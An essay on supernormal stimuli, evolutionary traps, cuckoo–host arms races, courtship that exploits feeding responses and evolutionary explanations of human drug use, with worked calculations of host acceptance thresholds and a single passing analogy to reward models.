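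The gulls preferred some dummy eggs to real ones. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes the supernormal egg as slightly larger and more finely speckled than the gulls' own. But dummies that were too broad or too long for their size did slightly worse than normally shaped ones. The gulls also preferred green dummies to brown ones, although brown is the most common background colour of their real eggs.

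Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on their parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip. They thought this was because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from an angle that makes it look thin. Later experiments gave this idea little support, but they did find that chicks choose food with some of the same features, such as redness and thinness, so the rod may appeal to a preference that evolved for feeding.

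Tinbergen's best-known result is that chicks prefer a red patch to other colours, but in his original data they pecked more at a black patch. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, traced how Tinbergen's later accounts drifted away from those data, and discussed whether his expectations had biased him, in a paper whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues then repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). According to a news report quoted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, the chicks again pecked more at black under the original design, but tended to peck more at red when the researchers showed every colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done. Tinbergen was therefore right about red, although his first experiment hadn't shown it. The preference for a long, thin bill is a separate finding.

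### How a response can peak beyond anything natural

Part of the explanation is generalisation, the tendency to treat a new object like a familiar one that resembles it. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a disc 10 cm wide and nothing for pecking at one 8 cm wide. It becomes readier to peck at the first and more reluctant to peck at the second, and each effect spreads to discs of similar size. The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that the response to any disc is the readiness minus the reluctance. The table shows these effects if readiness peaks at 100, reluctance peaks at 60, and both fall off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

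| Disc width | Readiness to peck | Reluctance | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 cm | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 10 cm | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 11 cm | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 12 cm | 61 | 8 | 53 |

The pigeon responds most to the 11 cm disc, which it has never seen. This disc is a little less like the rewarded one, but a good deal less like the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Hanson demonstrated it in 1959 by training pigeons to peck at a 550-nanometre light. Birds that had also learned to ignore a slightly longer wavelength later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, further from the wavelength they had learned to ignore.

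Selection could produce the same bias without any learning. If small round objects in a gull's nest were often stones or debris, and nothing worthless was larger than an egg, then gulls that favoured larger objects would have made fewer mistakes. A bias towards still larger eggs would have done no harm until Baerends gave the gulls oversized dummies. A reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, can make a similar mistake when those answers become very different from the examples it learned from.

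Peak shift doesn't fully explain supernormal stimuli. Simple subtraction predicts that birds that learned what to avoid will peck less at their shifted peak than birds that didn't will at theirs, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more. Peak shift also explains the direction of errors like the gulls' better than their size. The shift is usually small, whereas an oystercatcher may choose an egg several times the normal size. Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist, who reviewed a century of generalisation experiments in 2003, found that responses along scales of intensity, such as loudness, often keep rising well past the training stimulus.

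### Beetles, bottles and evolutionary traps

In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. They suggested that the brown glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps resembled a female's wing cases. In a test quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), they laid four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and all stayed until the researchers removed them. One male at the roadside held on while ants bit his genitals.

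Biologists call a case like this an evolutionary trap, a term Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues introduced in 2002. A trap forms when the environment changes so quickly that a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. The good choice may have become worse, or something new may produce the same cue. Mayflies, for example, find water by the way it polarises light. Dry asphalt polarises light in a similar way, sometimes more strongly, so mayflies lay eggs on roads. The harm is greatest when animals prefer the bad option, because they then choose it even when a good one is nearby.

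Animals do not always evolve to avoid a trap. Six beetles are too few to show how much the bottles reduced the population's reproduction, and a beetle that never meets a bottle gains nothing from being warier. Gwynne offered another reason in an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional mistake does a male little harm, whereas a female loses much more by making one. A male that ignored anything slightly unlike a female would avoid bottles but might also miss females. However, Rentz pointed out in the same interview that the ground around the more attractive bottles was littered with pieces of beetles that ants had killed, so some of these mistakes were fatal.

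Populations sometimes start to escape a trap. In 2016 Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported an experiment on ermine moths, which fly to artificial lights and often die there. They collected caterpillars from dark and brightly lit places, raised them under the same conditions and tested the adults. Moths from the lit places flew to the light less often. The adults had no earlier experience of street lamps, so the difference was probably inherited. A defence is more likely to spread against street lamps than against scattered bottles, because nearly every moth in a town is exposed to the lamps. It is less clear whether moths that fly to lights less also fly less in general, and so find fewer mates and flowers.

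### How suspicious should a bird be?

A cuckoo's egg is also a fake, but it does its victims more harm than a bottle does and it can evolve. Davies describes how a female common cuckoo takes less than ten seconds to remove an egg from a reed warbler's nest and lay her own. Her chick usually hatches first and pushes everything else out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it for about five weeks. Species that cuckoos can't use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. This suggests that hosts evolved this rejection in response to cuckoos.

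A host that throws out odd eggs will sometimes throw out its own. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve modeled how an animal should balance this error against the error of accepting a fake. In his models the animal compares what it meets with an internal template and rejects anything that differs by more than a certain amount, called the acceptance threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items. The best threshold depends on how common the fakes are and how much harm each error does.

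Suppose that accepting a cuckoo's egg costs a host four young. A moderately suspicious host detects 80 per cent of cuckoo eggs, but it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of nests without one, at a cost of one chick. If *p* is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo's egg, then

expected loss from accepting every egg = 4*p*

expected loss from moderate suspicion = 0.2 × 4*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

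When cuckoos lay in 5 per cent of nests, a host that accepts every egg loses an average of 0.2 young per nest, while a moderately suspicious host loses 0.0875, so it is better to reject suspicious eggs. At 1 per cent, the losses are 0.04 and 0.0575, so it is better to accept every egg. The losses are equal at about 1.5 per cent. The table also includes a stricter host, which detects 95 per cent of cuckoo eggs but raises a false alarm in 15 per cent of nests without one.

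| Nests with a cuckoo's egg | Accept every egg | Moderate suspicion | Strict suspicion | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.0575 | 0.1505 | Accept |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.0875 | 0.1525 | Moderate |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.275 | 0.165 | Strict |

Real reed warblers face worse odds when a cuckoo's egg closely matches their own. Davies and his colleagues estimated that a warbler trying to reject such an egg picks the wrong one 30 per cent of the time. Even when it picks correctly, it cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. In a nest with a cuckoo's egg, rejection therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of the warbler's eggs, while acceptance saves none. In a nest without one, false alarms reduce the average from 4 eggs to about 3.6. On these figures, rejecting a well-matched egg is better than accepting it only if cuckoos lay in more than 19 per cent of nests.

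At Davies's study sites, cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests in the first year and 9 per cent in the second, compared with an average of 6 per cent for Britain. The warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs, but rejected 56 per cent when the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A warbler certain that a cuckoo had laid in its nest should always reject, but cuckoos sometimes visit nests only to inspect them, so seeing a cuckoo doesn't prove that it has laid an egg.

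Warblers also reject fewer foreign eggs when cuckoos become scarce. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of nests with a cuckoo's egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched model eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies calculated that this was too fast for genetic change. Warblers seem to have evolved an ability to adjust their suspicion to the risk, which lets them avoid much of the downside of a defence when they don't need it.

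### Tests of the threshold models

In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve and found that only 45 had used his models to make a prediction. About 80 per cent of these reported results that agreed with the prediction, 11 per cent reported partial agreement and 9 per cent disagreement. This is a good record, but more than three-quarters of the predictions came from the simplest of Reeve's six models, and researchers may be less likely to publish failed predictions. Scharf and colleagues, who include Reeve, say their review is not a formal meta-analysis.

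One species of paper wasp should have become stricter towards intruders after a parasitic wasp invaded its nest, but the hosts accepted more intruders and also rejected more of their own nestmates. Changing the threshold for acceptance alone would reduce one error while increasing the other, so the parasites may have been interfering with the hosts' ability to recognise nestmates.

Some birds also seem to judge an egg by the direction in which its color differs from their own eggs, rather than by the overall difference. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes experiments in which thrushes rejected eggs browner than their own but tolerated eggs that were just as different in the blue-green direction. Mockingbirds, great reed warblers and redstarts show a similar bias. Like a gull's preference for larger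 eggs, this rule protects against errors in only one direction. It works well as long as the parasitic eggs a host encounters are brown, but a parasite that laid unusually blue eggs could escape rejection.

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The dunnock, a small brown bird, lays plain turquoise eggs but will sit on a cuckoo's pale brown speckled one. Davies weighs two explanations. Such hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, or acceptance may be their best policy because rejecting eggs does more harm than good. The best evidence for a time lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American bird that also lays in other species' nests and has spread as people cleared forests. Its old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, reject its eggs more than forest species that met it recently. Old hosts that lose more young to cowbirds also reject more, a pattern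 not found among the new hosts.

But accepting a parasite's egg can also be better than rejecting it. Birds with small bills may be unable to lift or pierce a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they must either raise the cowbird or desert the whole clutch. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the nests of magpies that reject their eggs, and these magpies accept more eggs later. Davies concludes that nature probably contains both kinds of case.

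### Why a bird that rejects eggs may still feed a cuckoo chick

Reed warblers that can spot an egg slightly different from their own will feed a cuckoo chick until it weighs six times as much as they do. In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation based on how birds learn to recognize their offspring. Many hosts learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch includes a cuckoo's egg, the bird sees it alongside its own eggs and learns to accept both kinds. It loses some protection against cuckoos but doesn't reject its own eggs.

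Learning from the first brood of chicks is much riskier, because a cuckoo chick is soon the only one in the nest. A host that learned from it would reject its own young in every later year. A simplified calculation shows how serious this is. Let *p* again be the proportion of nests with a cuckoo, and let *b* be the number of extra young a host raises by abandoning a cuckoo chick early and nesting again. A host that learned correctly, which has probability 1 − *p*, gains *b* in each later nest that has a cuckoo. A host that learned wrongly, which has probability *p*, loses four young in each later nest that does not. Compared with accepting every chick, the average gain from learning is therefore

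*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*b* − 4) per later nest

Learning is worthwhile only if *b* is more than 4, however common cuckoos are. By the time a host can recognise a cuckoo chick, the host's own eggs are usually gone, and a second attempt late in the season is unlikely to make up for a full brood, so accepting every chick is the better rule. If this argument is right, hosts should also discriminate among chicks more often when the parasite grows up beside their own young. Some parasitic African finches are raised alongside their hosts' chicks and closely match their mouth markings, which suggests those hosts do discriminate.

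Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that this explains most real cases. Lotem's model assumes that first-time breeders must learn what to reject, but first-time breeders in many species already reject foreign eggs. Grim prefers an explanation based on how often hosts encounter cuckoo chicks. If cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests and hosts remove 90 per cent of the eggs, only 2 per cent of nests contain a cuckoo chick. A good defence against eggs therefore weakens selection for a defence against chicks. On this view, chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that fail to stop cuckoos at the egg stage.

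Australia's superb fairy-wren fits this prediction. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that fairy-wrens abandoned 40 per cent of nests containing a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which lays mainly in fairy-wren nests. They abandoned every nest containing a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally lays there. According to Feeney and Langmore (2015), in *Superb Fairy-wrens (Malurus cyaneus) increase vigilance near their nest*, fairy-wrens very rarely reject eggs, and the share of nests with a cuckoo ranged from zero to 37 per cent across breeding seasons.

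Fairy-wrens sometimes abandon a single chick of their own by mistake, because a lone chick is one of the cues they use to detect cuckoos, though the 2003 study found no case of birds deserting a normal brood. In *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues combined 20 years of observations with experiments in which they swapped chicks and reduced broods. Females were more likely to abandon a lone chick when adult cuckoos were around. Experienced females were also better than first-time breeders at telling a lone cuckoo from a lone fairy-wren, so learning does help this species recognize cuckoo chicks, contrary to the simplest reading of Lotem's argument.

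Other Australian hosts, the gerygones, pick up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throw them out. In one of the two studies that Grim discusses, the parents did this almost immediately after the cuckoo hatched and made no errors, though the sample was small. Acting this early saves the whole brood, which removes the main reason rejecting a chick would bring so little benefit.

The cuckoos have changed in response. Langmore, Grealy and colleagues found in *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos* that chick rejection selects for cuckoo chicks that look like the host's own. Where one species of bronze-cuckoo uses several hosts, its populations have diverged genetically and in appearance to match them.

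A common cuckoo chick needs less disguise, but it still has to persuade its hosts to bring enough food. Davies reports that reed warblers fed a single blackbird or song thrush chick less than a cuckoo chick of the same weight. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's rapid begging call, the warblers fed the substitute as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect, so the call seems to work by imitating several chicks at once. Hosts bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as an average brood of their own. They can work harder than this for a short time, so the chick doesn't push them to their limit. A stronger fake might exhaust the foster parents the chick depends on.

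### Courtship that looks like food

Some males attract females by imitating food. The male water mite *Neumania papillator* trembles his legs near a female, producing vibrations like those of her prey, and she often turns and clutches him. Heather Proctor found in 1991 that hungry females responded more than well-fed ones, as expected if the display triggers their feeding response. Responding may do the female little harm, but a display that leads her to mate too often, or with a poor male, reduces her fitness.

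In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice proposed a cycle they called chase-away selection. A new male trait happens to trigger a bias that females already have. Females that respond too readily leave fewer offspring, so selection raises the level of stimulation needed to attract them. Males with a more exaggerated trait then mate more, and the cycle repeats. An elaborate ornament may therefore be a sign that females have become less responsive to it. In older theories, females prefer the ornament because it indicates a good mate, or because their sons will inherit it.

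The model predicts that females will respond less to an ornament if the males of their species have carried it for a long time. Alexandra Basolo's work on swordtails, small fish whose males have a long tail extension called a sword, fits this prediction. She found that females of a related species whose males lack swords preferred males with artificial ones, and that this preference was stronger than in female swordtails. Thomas Getty objected in 1999 that chase-away selection is hard to tell apart from a system in which the ornament gives noisy but reliable information about males.

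Holland and Rice tested the underlying conflict more directly in fruit flies, whose males harm females during courtship and mating. For 47 generations they kept each female with a single male, so a male gained nothing by harming his mate. The males became less harmful, and the females lost some of their resistance to ordinary males. The experiment supports the idea that females evolve resistance when males exploit them and lose it when the pressure stops. It didn't test whether this happens with ornaments.

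In several species of goodeids, a family of Mexican freshwater fish, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail that resembles a wriggling worm. Females bite at the band and also find it sexually attractive. In 2005, Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez compared species and found that females bit less in those where the males' band was well developed than in those where it was rudimentary. Sexual attraction to the band was about equally strong in both groups, and this attraction seems to be older than the band itself.

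Females had thus lost much of the feeding response to the fake while remaining attracted to the males. Resistance appeared in feeding rather than mating, contrary to what Holland and Rice expected. This suggests that selection can sometimes separate two uses of a shared cue, which makes a defence less harmful to the animal. Macías Garcia and Ramirez argue that the band, which burdens the males that carry it, now gives females honest information about them, so females may have little reason to resist it further. They compared only a few related species, and other differences between them could have contributed. In 2012 Macías Garcia and Yolitzi Saldívar Lemus linked the females' resistance to the harm of being distracted while foraging.

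Guppies show no such separation. In 2002 Helen Rodd and colleagues compared populations in Trinidad, where guppies eat orange fruit that falls into streams. In populations where fish pecked more at orange discs, females also more strongly preferred males with more orange on their bodies.

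## Do drugs hijack the brain, or did brains evolve to manage them?

People take drugs that shorten their lives, and the usual explanation is that drugs trigger reward circuits that evolved for food and sex. Many neuroscientists assume the evolutionary claims behind this explanation, but a small group of anthropologists disputes them. They point out that most popular drugs are plant poisons, that the human body reacts to them as poisons, and that animals have been eating such poisons for hundreds of millions of years. They think the brain evolved to manage drugs, and perhaps to benefit from them. The evidence suggests that people have good defences against the toxic effects of drugs but much weaker ones against the rewarding effects, especially when a drug is pure and reaches the brain quickly.

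### The hijack hypothesis

Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, call the standard view of drug use the hijack hypothesis. It has three premises: drugs are evolutionarily new, taking them brings no fitness benefit, and they activate circuits that evolved for other rewards. The neuroscientist Roy Wise argued for the first premise in 2000, calling addiction "quite a recent phenomenon" that depends on fire for smoking, the hypodermic needle, and the cork and bottle for storing alcohol. Ann Kelley and Kent Berridge wrote in 2002 that people learned to stimulate the reward system artificially through "a quirk of evolutionary fate". The idea is still current. Nora Volkow, a former director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, said in 2025 that drugs are "basically hijacking the main motivational drive circuit" (quoted in Hagen's 2025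 talk, *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating and the evolution of “recreational” drug use*).

Randolph Nesse and Berridge had published a more careful version in 1997, *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*. They argue that pure drugs and direct routes into the body are the new features of our environment, and that these bypass the systems that normally process information. A drug that produces good feelings falsely signals a fitness benefit. People may keep taking it after it stops giving them pleasure, because "wanting" can outlast "liking". Drugs that block bad feelings can also do harm, since anxiety and pain are useful defences, but Nesse and Berridge think these drugs are often safe to use.

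This version could be true even if people have chewed mild plant drugs for a very long time. But Nesse and Berridge also expected that "hundreds of generations of exposure" would have produced resistance. Whether it would depends on how common and harmful the exposure was. When few animals encounter a hijack, even a useful defence can take well over a thousand generations to spread.

The third premise has the best support. As described earlier, most of the neurons that cocaine activated in one reward region of the mouse brain also responded to food or water. However, David Nutt and colleagues, quoted in *Pavlov's dogs, dopamine and drug use* (2015), argue that dopamine is central to addiction to stimulants but has "a less important role, if any" in addiction to opiates and cannabis. A drug could still hijack a reward circuit by another chemical route, so their argument weakens the dopamine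 theory more than it weakens the hijack hypothesis.

### Why would a plant reward the animal that eats it?

Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, argue that nicotine, cocaine, morphine and similar drugs evolved because they deterred plant-eaters. An animal that found these chemicals rewarding would eat the plant and harm both the plant and itself, so selection on both plants and animals should have made them unpleasant. Sullivan and colleagues call the conflict between this view and neuroscientific accounts of these drugs as rewarding the paradox of drug reward.

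The evidence on nicotine comes mostly from *Nicotiana attenuata*, a North American tobacco attacked by more than 20 kinds of herbivore. Plants genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf area as normal plants. In other work, plants treated with a plant hormone to raise their levels of nicotine and other defences lost fewer leaves to mammals and produced more viable seed. Where nothing was eating the plants, though, the treatment reduced seed production by 26 per cent. Tobacco limits this loss by making more nicotine after an attack and concentrating it in young leaves, stems and reproductive organs.

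Even so, the reward could be an accident. In *Ecology and neurobiology of toxin avoidance and the paradox of drug reward*, Hagen, Sullivan and colleagues (2009) discuss several ways this could happen. For example, the plant's main enemies may be insects, which use dopamine to learn what to avoid, whereas mammals use it to learn about rewards. A chemical that deters insects might therefore be rewarding to mammals. Hagen and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because cocaine seems to poison insects through a different transmitter, octopamine.

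Reward may also be a side effect that appears only at low doses. Andrew Barron and colleagues gave honeybees a little cocaine and found that the bees danced more after foraging, as if they overestimated the value of the flowers they had visited. The much higher doses in coca leaves disrupt an insect's control of its movements, which may be why the plant evolved to make cocaine.

Another possibility, suggested by Nesse, is that people may simply have discovered the few plant alkaloids that happen to trigger human reward circuits. Chemists have identified more than 29,000 of these compounds, including nicotine, cocaine and morphine. This explanation is hard to rule out because it requires only a few accidents among thousands of chemicals and a species that tries many plants. It also implies that the popular drugs are a biased sample of plant poisons. Nicotine is the only one of these drugs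 that researchers have conclusively shown to defend the plant, although early evidence suggests that several others do too.

Hagen and colleagues reply that an accident would explain how a drug activates reward circuits, but not why people did not evolve an aversion strong enough to outweigh the reward. After all, the body readily recognises these drugs as poisons.

### How the body recognises nicotine

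Nicotine tastes bitter. Humans have about 25 working genes for bitter receptors but only three for sweet and savoury ones, because poisons are far more varied than nutrients. These receptors are in the gut as well as the mouth. Someone who isn't used to nicotine can start sweating and feel dizzy and nauseous after absorbing 0.6 mg, about as much as one light cigarette supplies. A dose of 4 to 8 mg often causes vomiting, which removes any poison still in the stomach.

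Animals also learn to avoid what made them ill. If researchers inject rats with nicotine after the rats drink a saccharin solution, the rats later drink less of it. These taste aversions often need only one pairing, and can form even when the illness comes long after the taste. Most classes of psychoactive drug produce taste aversions, including drugs that the same animals will work to obtain.

The liver breaks down nicotine with enzymes from the cytochrome P450 family. The family is billions of years old, but its role in detoxifying food expanded after plants and animals spread on land about 400 million years ago. Sullivan and colleagues use the genes for these enzymes to test the premise that drugs are new in human evolution. If people's ancestors had stopped eating plant poisons, mutations that break the enzymes should have accumulated, as they did in the gene for the cat's sweet receptor.

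Sullivan and colleagues cite a study of 11 of these genes in 93 people of varied ancestry. Differences that alter the enzyme were 0.27 times as common as silent ones, after adjusting for how many of each kind were possible. For *CYP2A6*, whose enzyme breaks down most nicotine, the ratio was 0.08. A ratio well below 1 suggests that selection has been removing changes to the enzyme.

Some gene variants also seem to match local drug plants. Extra working copies of *CYP2D6*, a gene whose enzyme breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds, are common in Turkey, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The opium poppy is native to the Turkish region, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a plant with amphetamine-like effects. But the enzyme also processes many other substances, so the match may be a coincidence.

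These findings are strong evidence that human ancestors regularly ate plant poisons. They are much weaker evidence that people evolved resistance to drug reward, because an enzyme that destroys a poison is useful whether or not the poison is pleasant, and it can leave a person just as vulnerable to hijacking. The enzyme may even make a habit worse. Smokers who clear nicotine quickly tend to smoke more, because the level in their blood falls sooner.

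### The neurotoxin regulation hypothesis

Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan propose that the brain has specialised mechanisms for controlling how much plant poison a person takes in. Animals that ate wild plants could never avoid such poisons entirely, and small amounts may have been useful. The best-known benefit they propose is protection against parasites that have nervous systems, such as intestinal worms.

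The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar that specialises in tobacco, shows how this could work. Nicotine in its food makes a healthy hornworm grow less efficiently. But some hornworms carry the larvae of a parasitic wasp. Nicotine harms these larvae more than it harms the caterpillar, and infected hornworms turn food into growth more efficiently when they eat it. A mechanism that regulated nicotine intake to the hornworm's benefit would therefore have to respond to infection, much as an appetite for salt responds to the body's need for sodium.

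Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan compare this hypothesis with the hijack hypothesis on dose, age and sex, and they add a prediction about parasites.

| | If drugs hijack reward circuits | If the brain regulates plant poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Nothing in the reward itself keeps intake low | Users keep the dose safely below a lethal one |
| Age | Children who enjoy sugar should enjoy drugs too, unless something restrains them | Children avoid drugs while their brains are developing |
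| Sex | Women should use drugs about as much as men, unless society restricts them | Women use less during their childbearing years, especially when pregnant |
| Parasites | Infection should make no particular difference | Infection raises intake and treatment lowers it |

The predictions concern why people start taking drugs. Hagen and colleagues leave addiction aside because long-term use changes the brain in ways that are hard to interpret in evolutionary terms. This is a serious limitation, since most of the harm from drugs comes from use by people who cannot stop.

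### Dose, age and sex

People smoke about 15 billion cigarettes a day, and hardly anyone dies of acute nicotine poisoning from smoking. Hagen and colleagues find this remarkable because, by the usual estimate, 30 to 60 mg of nicotine can kill an adult, and a smoker absorbs up to 2 mg from each cigarette. Smokers also adjust to weaker or stronger cigarettes, which keeps the nicotine in their blood fairly steady.

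The margin of safety may be wider than this. In 2014 the toxicologist Bernd Mayer traced the lethal-dose estimate to doubtful nineteenth-century self-experiments and argued that a fatal swallowed dose is more than 500 mg. A smoker also takes nicotine in many small puffs, feels each one within seconds, and can stop when it becomes unpleasant, so ordinary nausea and learning might be enough to prevent an overdose. Avoiding withdrawal symptoms could also explain why smokers keep a steady level of nicotine in their blood, without an evolved regulator.

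The age pattern is more striking. In an international survey of 85,052 people who had used alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or cocaine, Hagen and colleagues report almost no use before age 10, apart from some alcohol, and a steep rise from about 12. Blood tests confirm that young children don't smoke. Cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, is usually around 100 nanograms per millilitre in a smoker. Among 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, of whom 1,111 lived with a smoker, 99.4 per cent had levels of 10 or less. The highest level was 32.4, which a child could reach by breathing other people's smoke in a car.

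Nicotine disrupts brain development, so children risked more harm from it than adults did. Children are also more sensitive to at least some bitter tastes, and fussy about unfamiliar foods, especially between the ages of 2 and 6. To separate this aversion from the effect of laws and warnings, Hagen and colleagues look at caffeine. American children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, but they drink hardly any coffee, even though it isn't banned.

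The comparison supports the idea that bitterness puts children off and that sugar can hide it. It doesn't show that restrictions are unimportant, since many parents refuse to give their children coffee. Adolescents begin many other adult activities at about the age when they start using drugs. Hagen and colleagues note that the ages at which people first have sex follow a very similar curve, and suggest that drug use may advertise maturity to potential mates, but growing independence could explain both curves.

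Men use most drugs more than women do, though the gap varies widely between countries. In South Korea, blood or urine tests showed that 50.0 per cent of men and 13.9 per cent of women smoked, including many women who had not admitted it. The biology partly fits the idea that women's defences protect unborn and breastfed children. Before menopause, women break nicotine down faster than men do, and faster still during pregnancy. After menopause, the rate is about the same as in men. But some other enzymes work faster in men, and women have more adverse reactions to prescription drugs.

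In a much larger analysis, Hagen (2025) reports adjusted odds ratios for tobacco use from surveys of 3.7 million people in 67 low- and middle-income countries. The ratios for women were 0.84 for pregnancy, 0.88 for breastfeeding and 0.76 for marriage. If 10 per cent of otherwise similar women used tobacco, these ratios would imply use by 8.5 per cent of pregnant women, 8.9 per cent of breastfeeding women and 7.8 per cent of married women. The effects are in the predicted direction but small. Marriage has the largest effect, although being married does not in itself mean there is a fetus to protect. Among men, marriage is associated with higher odds of tobacco use (a ratio of 1.2). Social expectations probably account for a good part of the difference between the sexes.

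### Tobacco and worms among the Aka

In *Behavioral Ecology of Tobacco and Cannabis Use Among Aka Foragers*, Roulette (2015) tested the prediction about parasites among the Aka, Congo Basin foragers who smoke heavily, have many intestinal worms and can rarely get modern medicines for them. Ninety-five per cent of the men smoked, but few of the women. Men with more cotinine in their saliva had fewer worms, and those with more cotinine in the first year were less likely to be heavily reinfected by the second year.

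This correlation may exist because nicotine kills worms, but men with fewer worms may also be healthier and better able to obtain tobacco. Genes can help separate these possibilities because worms can't change the variant of *CYP2A6* a man was born with. Men whose variant breaks nicotine down slowly keep it in their blood for longer, so they should have fewer worms if nicotine kills them. Roulette found this among younger and older men but not across the whole sample, so the result is suggestive at best.

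In *Drugs are bad...for pathogens*, Hagen, Roulette and colleagues describe the most direct test, a randomised, double-blind trial with 191 men, nearly all of whom had hookworm. Some took 400 mg of albendazole, a standard worm treatment, and the others took a placebo. If infection drives smoking, removing the worms should reduce it.

The treatment worked on the worms. About two weeks later, the average egg score was 3.5 in the treated group and 13.7 in the placebo group. The effect on nicotine was much less clear. Cotinine rose by an average of 4 per cent in the treated group and 16 per cent in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.17). The distribution of changes did differ between the groups (*p* = 0.019), with more of the treated men at the low end. The researchers also found effects that depended on age and cannabis use, but such effects are easy to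 find by chance when a study checks several subgroups.

Roulette's thesis summarises the trial as showing that treatment reduced cotinine compared with placebo, a stronger claim than these averages support. Even a clear fall in cotinine would not prove that the treated men smoked less, because infection changes how quickly the liver processes drugs. They might have smoked as much as before but broken the nicotine down differently.

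Cannabis shows a similar correlation. Roulette's *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin* found that 70.9 per cent of men and 6.1 per cent of women used it, and that men with more of a cannabis by-product in their urine had fewer worms. But Hagen acknowledged in *Medical marijuana*, from WSU News, that nobody had directly shown that nicotine kills worms in people, and that cannabis had killed them only in a petri dish.

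*Homo medicus*, which Hagen and three colleagues published in 2023, extends the hypothesis to brain infections. It cites a study of people with epileptic seizures in which betel nut chewers averaged 1.4 seizures a month and the others averaged 3.3. Many of the participants probably had tapeworm larvae in the brain, and arecoline, the main drug in betel nut, can expel tapeworms from the gut. Nobody knows whether it also kills the larvae, and the study was observational, so chewing may not have caused the difference.

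Hagen and his co-authors call their hypotheses speculative. They also suggest that habitual drug use is mostly a permanent defence, which people maintain whether or not they are infected. That would explain why people in countries with few worms still smoke, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because drug use needn't fall when a doctor removes the worms.

### Alcohol

The case for long exposure is strongest for alcohol, which yeast makes from sugar in ripe fruit. Unlike plant poisons, alcohol supplies energy, about 7 kilocalories per gram, and it often comes with sugar, so a fruit-eating animal could benefit from tolerating it, or even from following its smell to food.

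In 2015 Matthew Carrigan and colleagues traced how primates became able to digest alcohol. They studied ADH4, an enzyme in the stomach, mouth and throat that begins to break alcohol down before it reaches the blood. They compared living primates to infer the enzyme's ancestral versions, then made these in the laboratory and tested them. The older versions barely broke down ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. About 10 million years ago, in a common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a single amino-acid change made the enzyme about 40 times as efficient. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that these apes were spending more time on the ground, where they would have found fallen, fermenting fruit.

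In 2025 Aleksey Maro, Robert Dudley and colleagues measured the ethanol in fruit that wild chimpanzees eat at sites in Uganda and Ivory Coast. The average, weighted by what the chimpanzees ate, was about 0.3 per cent. A chimpanzee eats roughly 4.5 kg of fruit a day, so it takes in about 14 g of ethanol, as much as in a standard American drink. Adjusted for the chimpanzee's smaller body, the dose is closer to two drinks for a human. The chimpanzees showed no obvious signs of being drunk, since they take in the ethanol slowly and with a lot of fruit.

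If apes ate a similar diet 10 million years ago, our lineage has a long history with alcohol, but high concentrations of it are new. Beer contains more than ten times as much ethanol by weight as the chimpanzees' fruit, and spirits about 100 times as much. An enzyme that can handle a day of eating figs may therefore do little against a glass of whisky.

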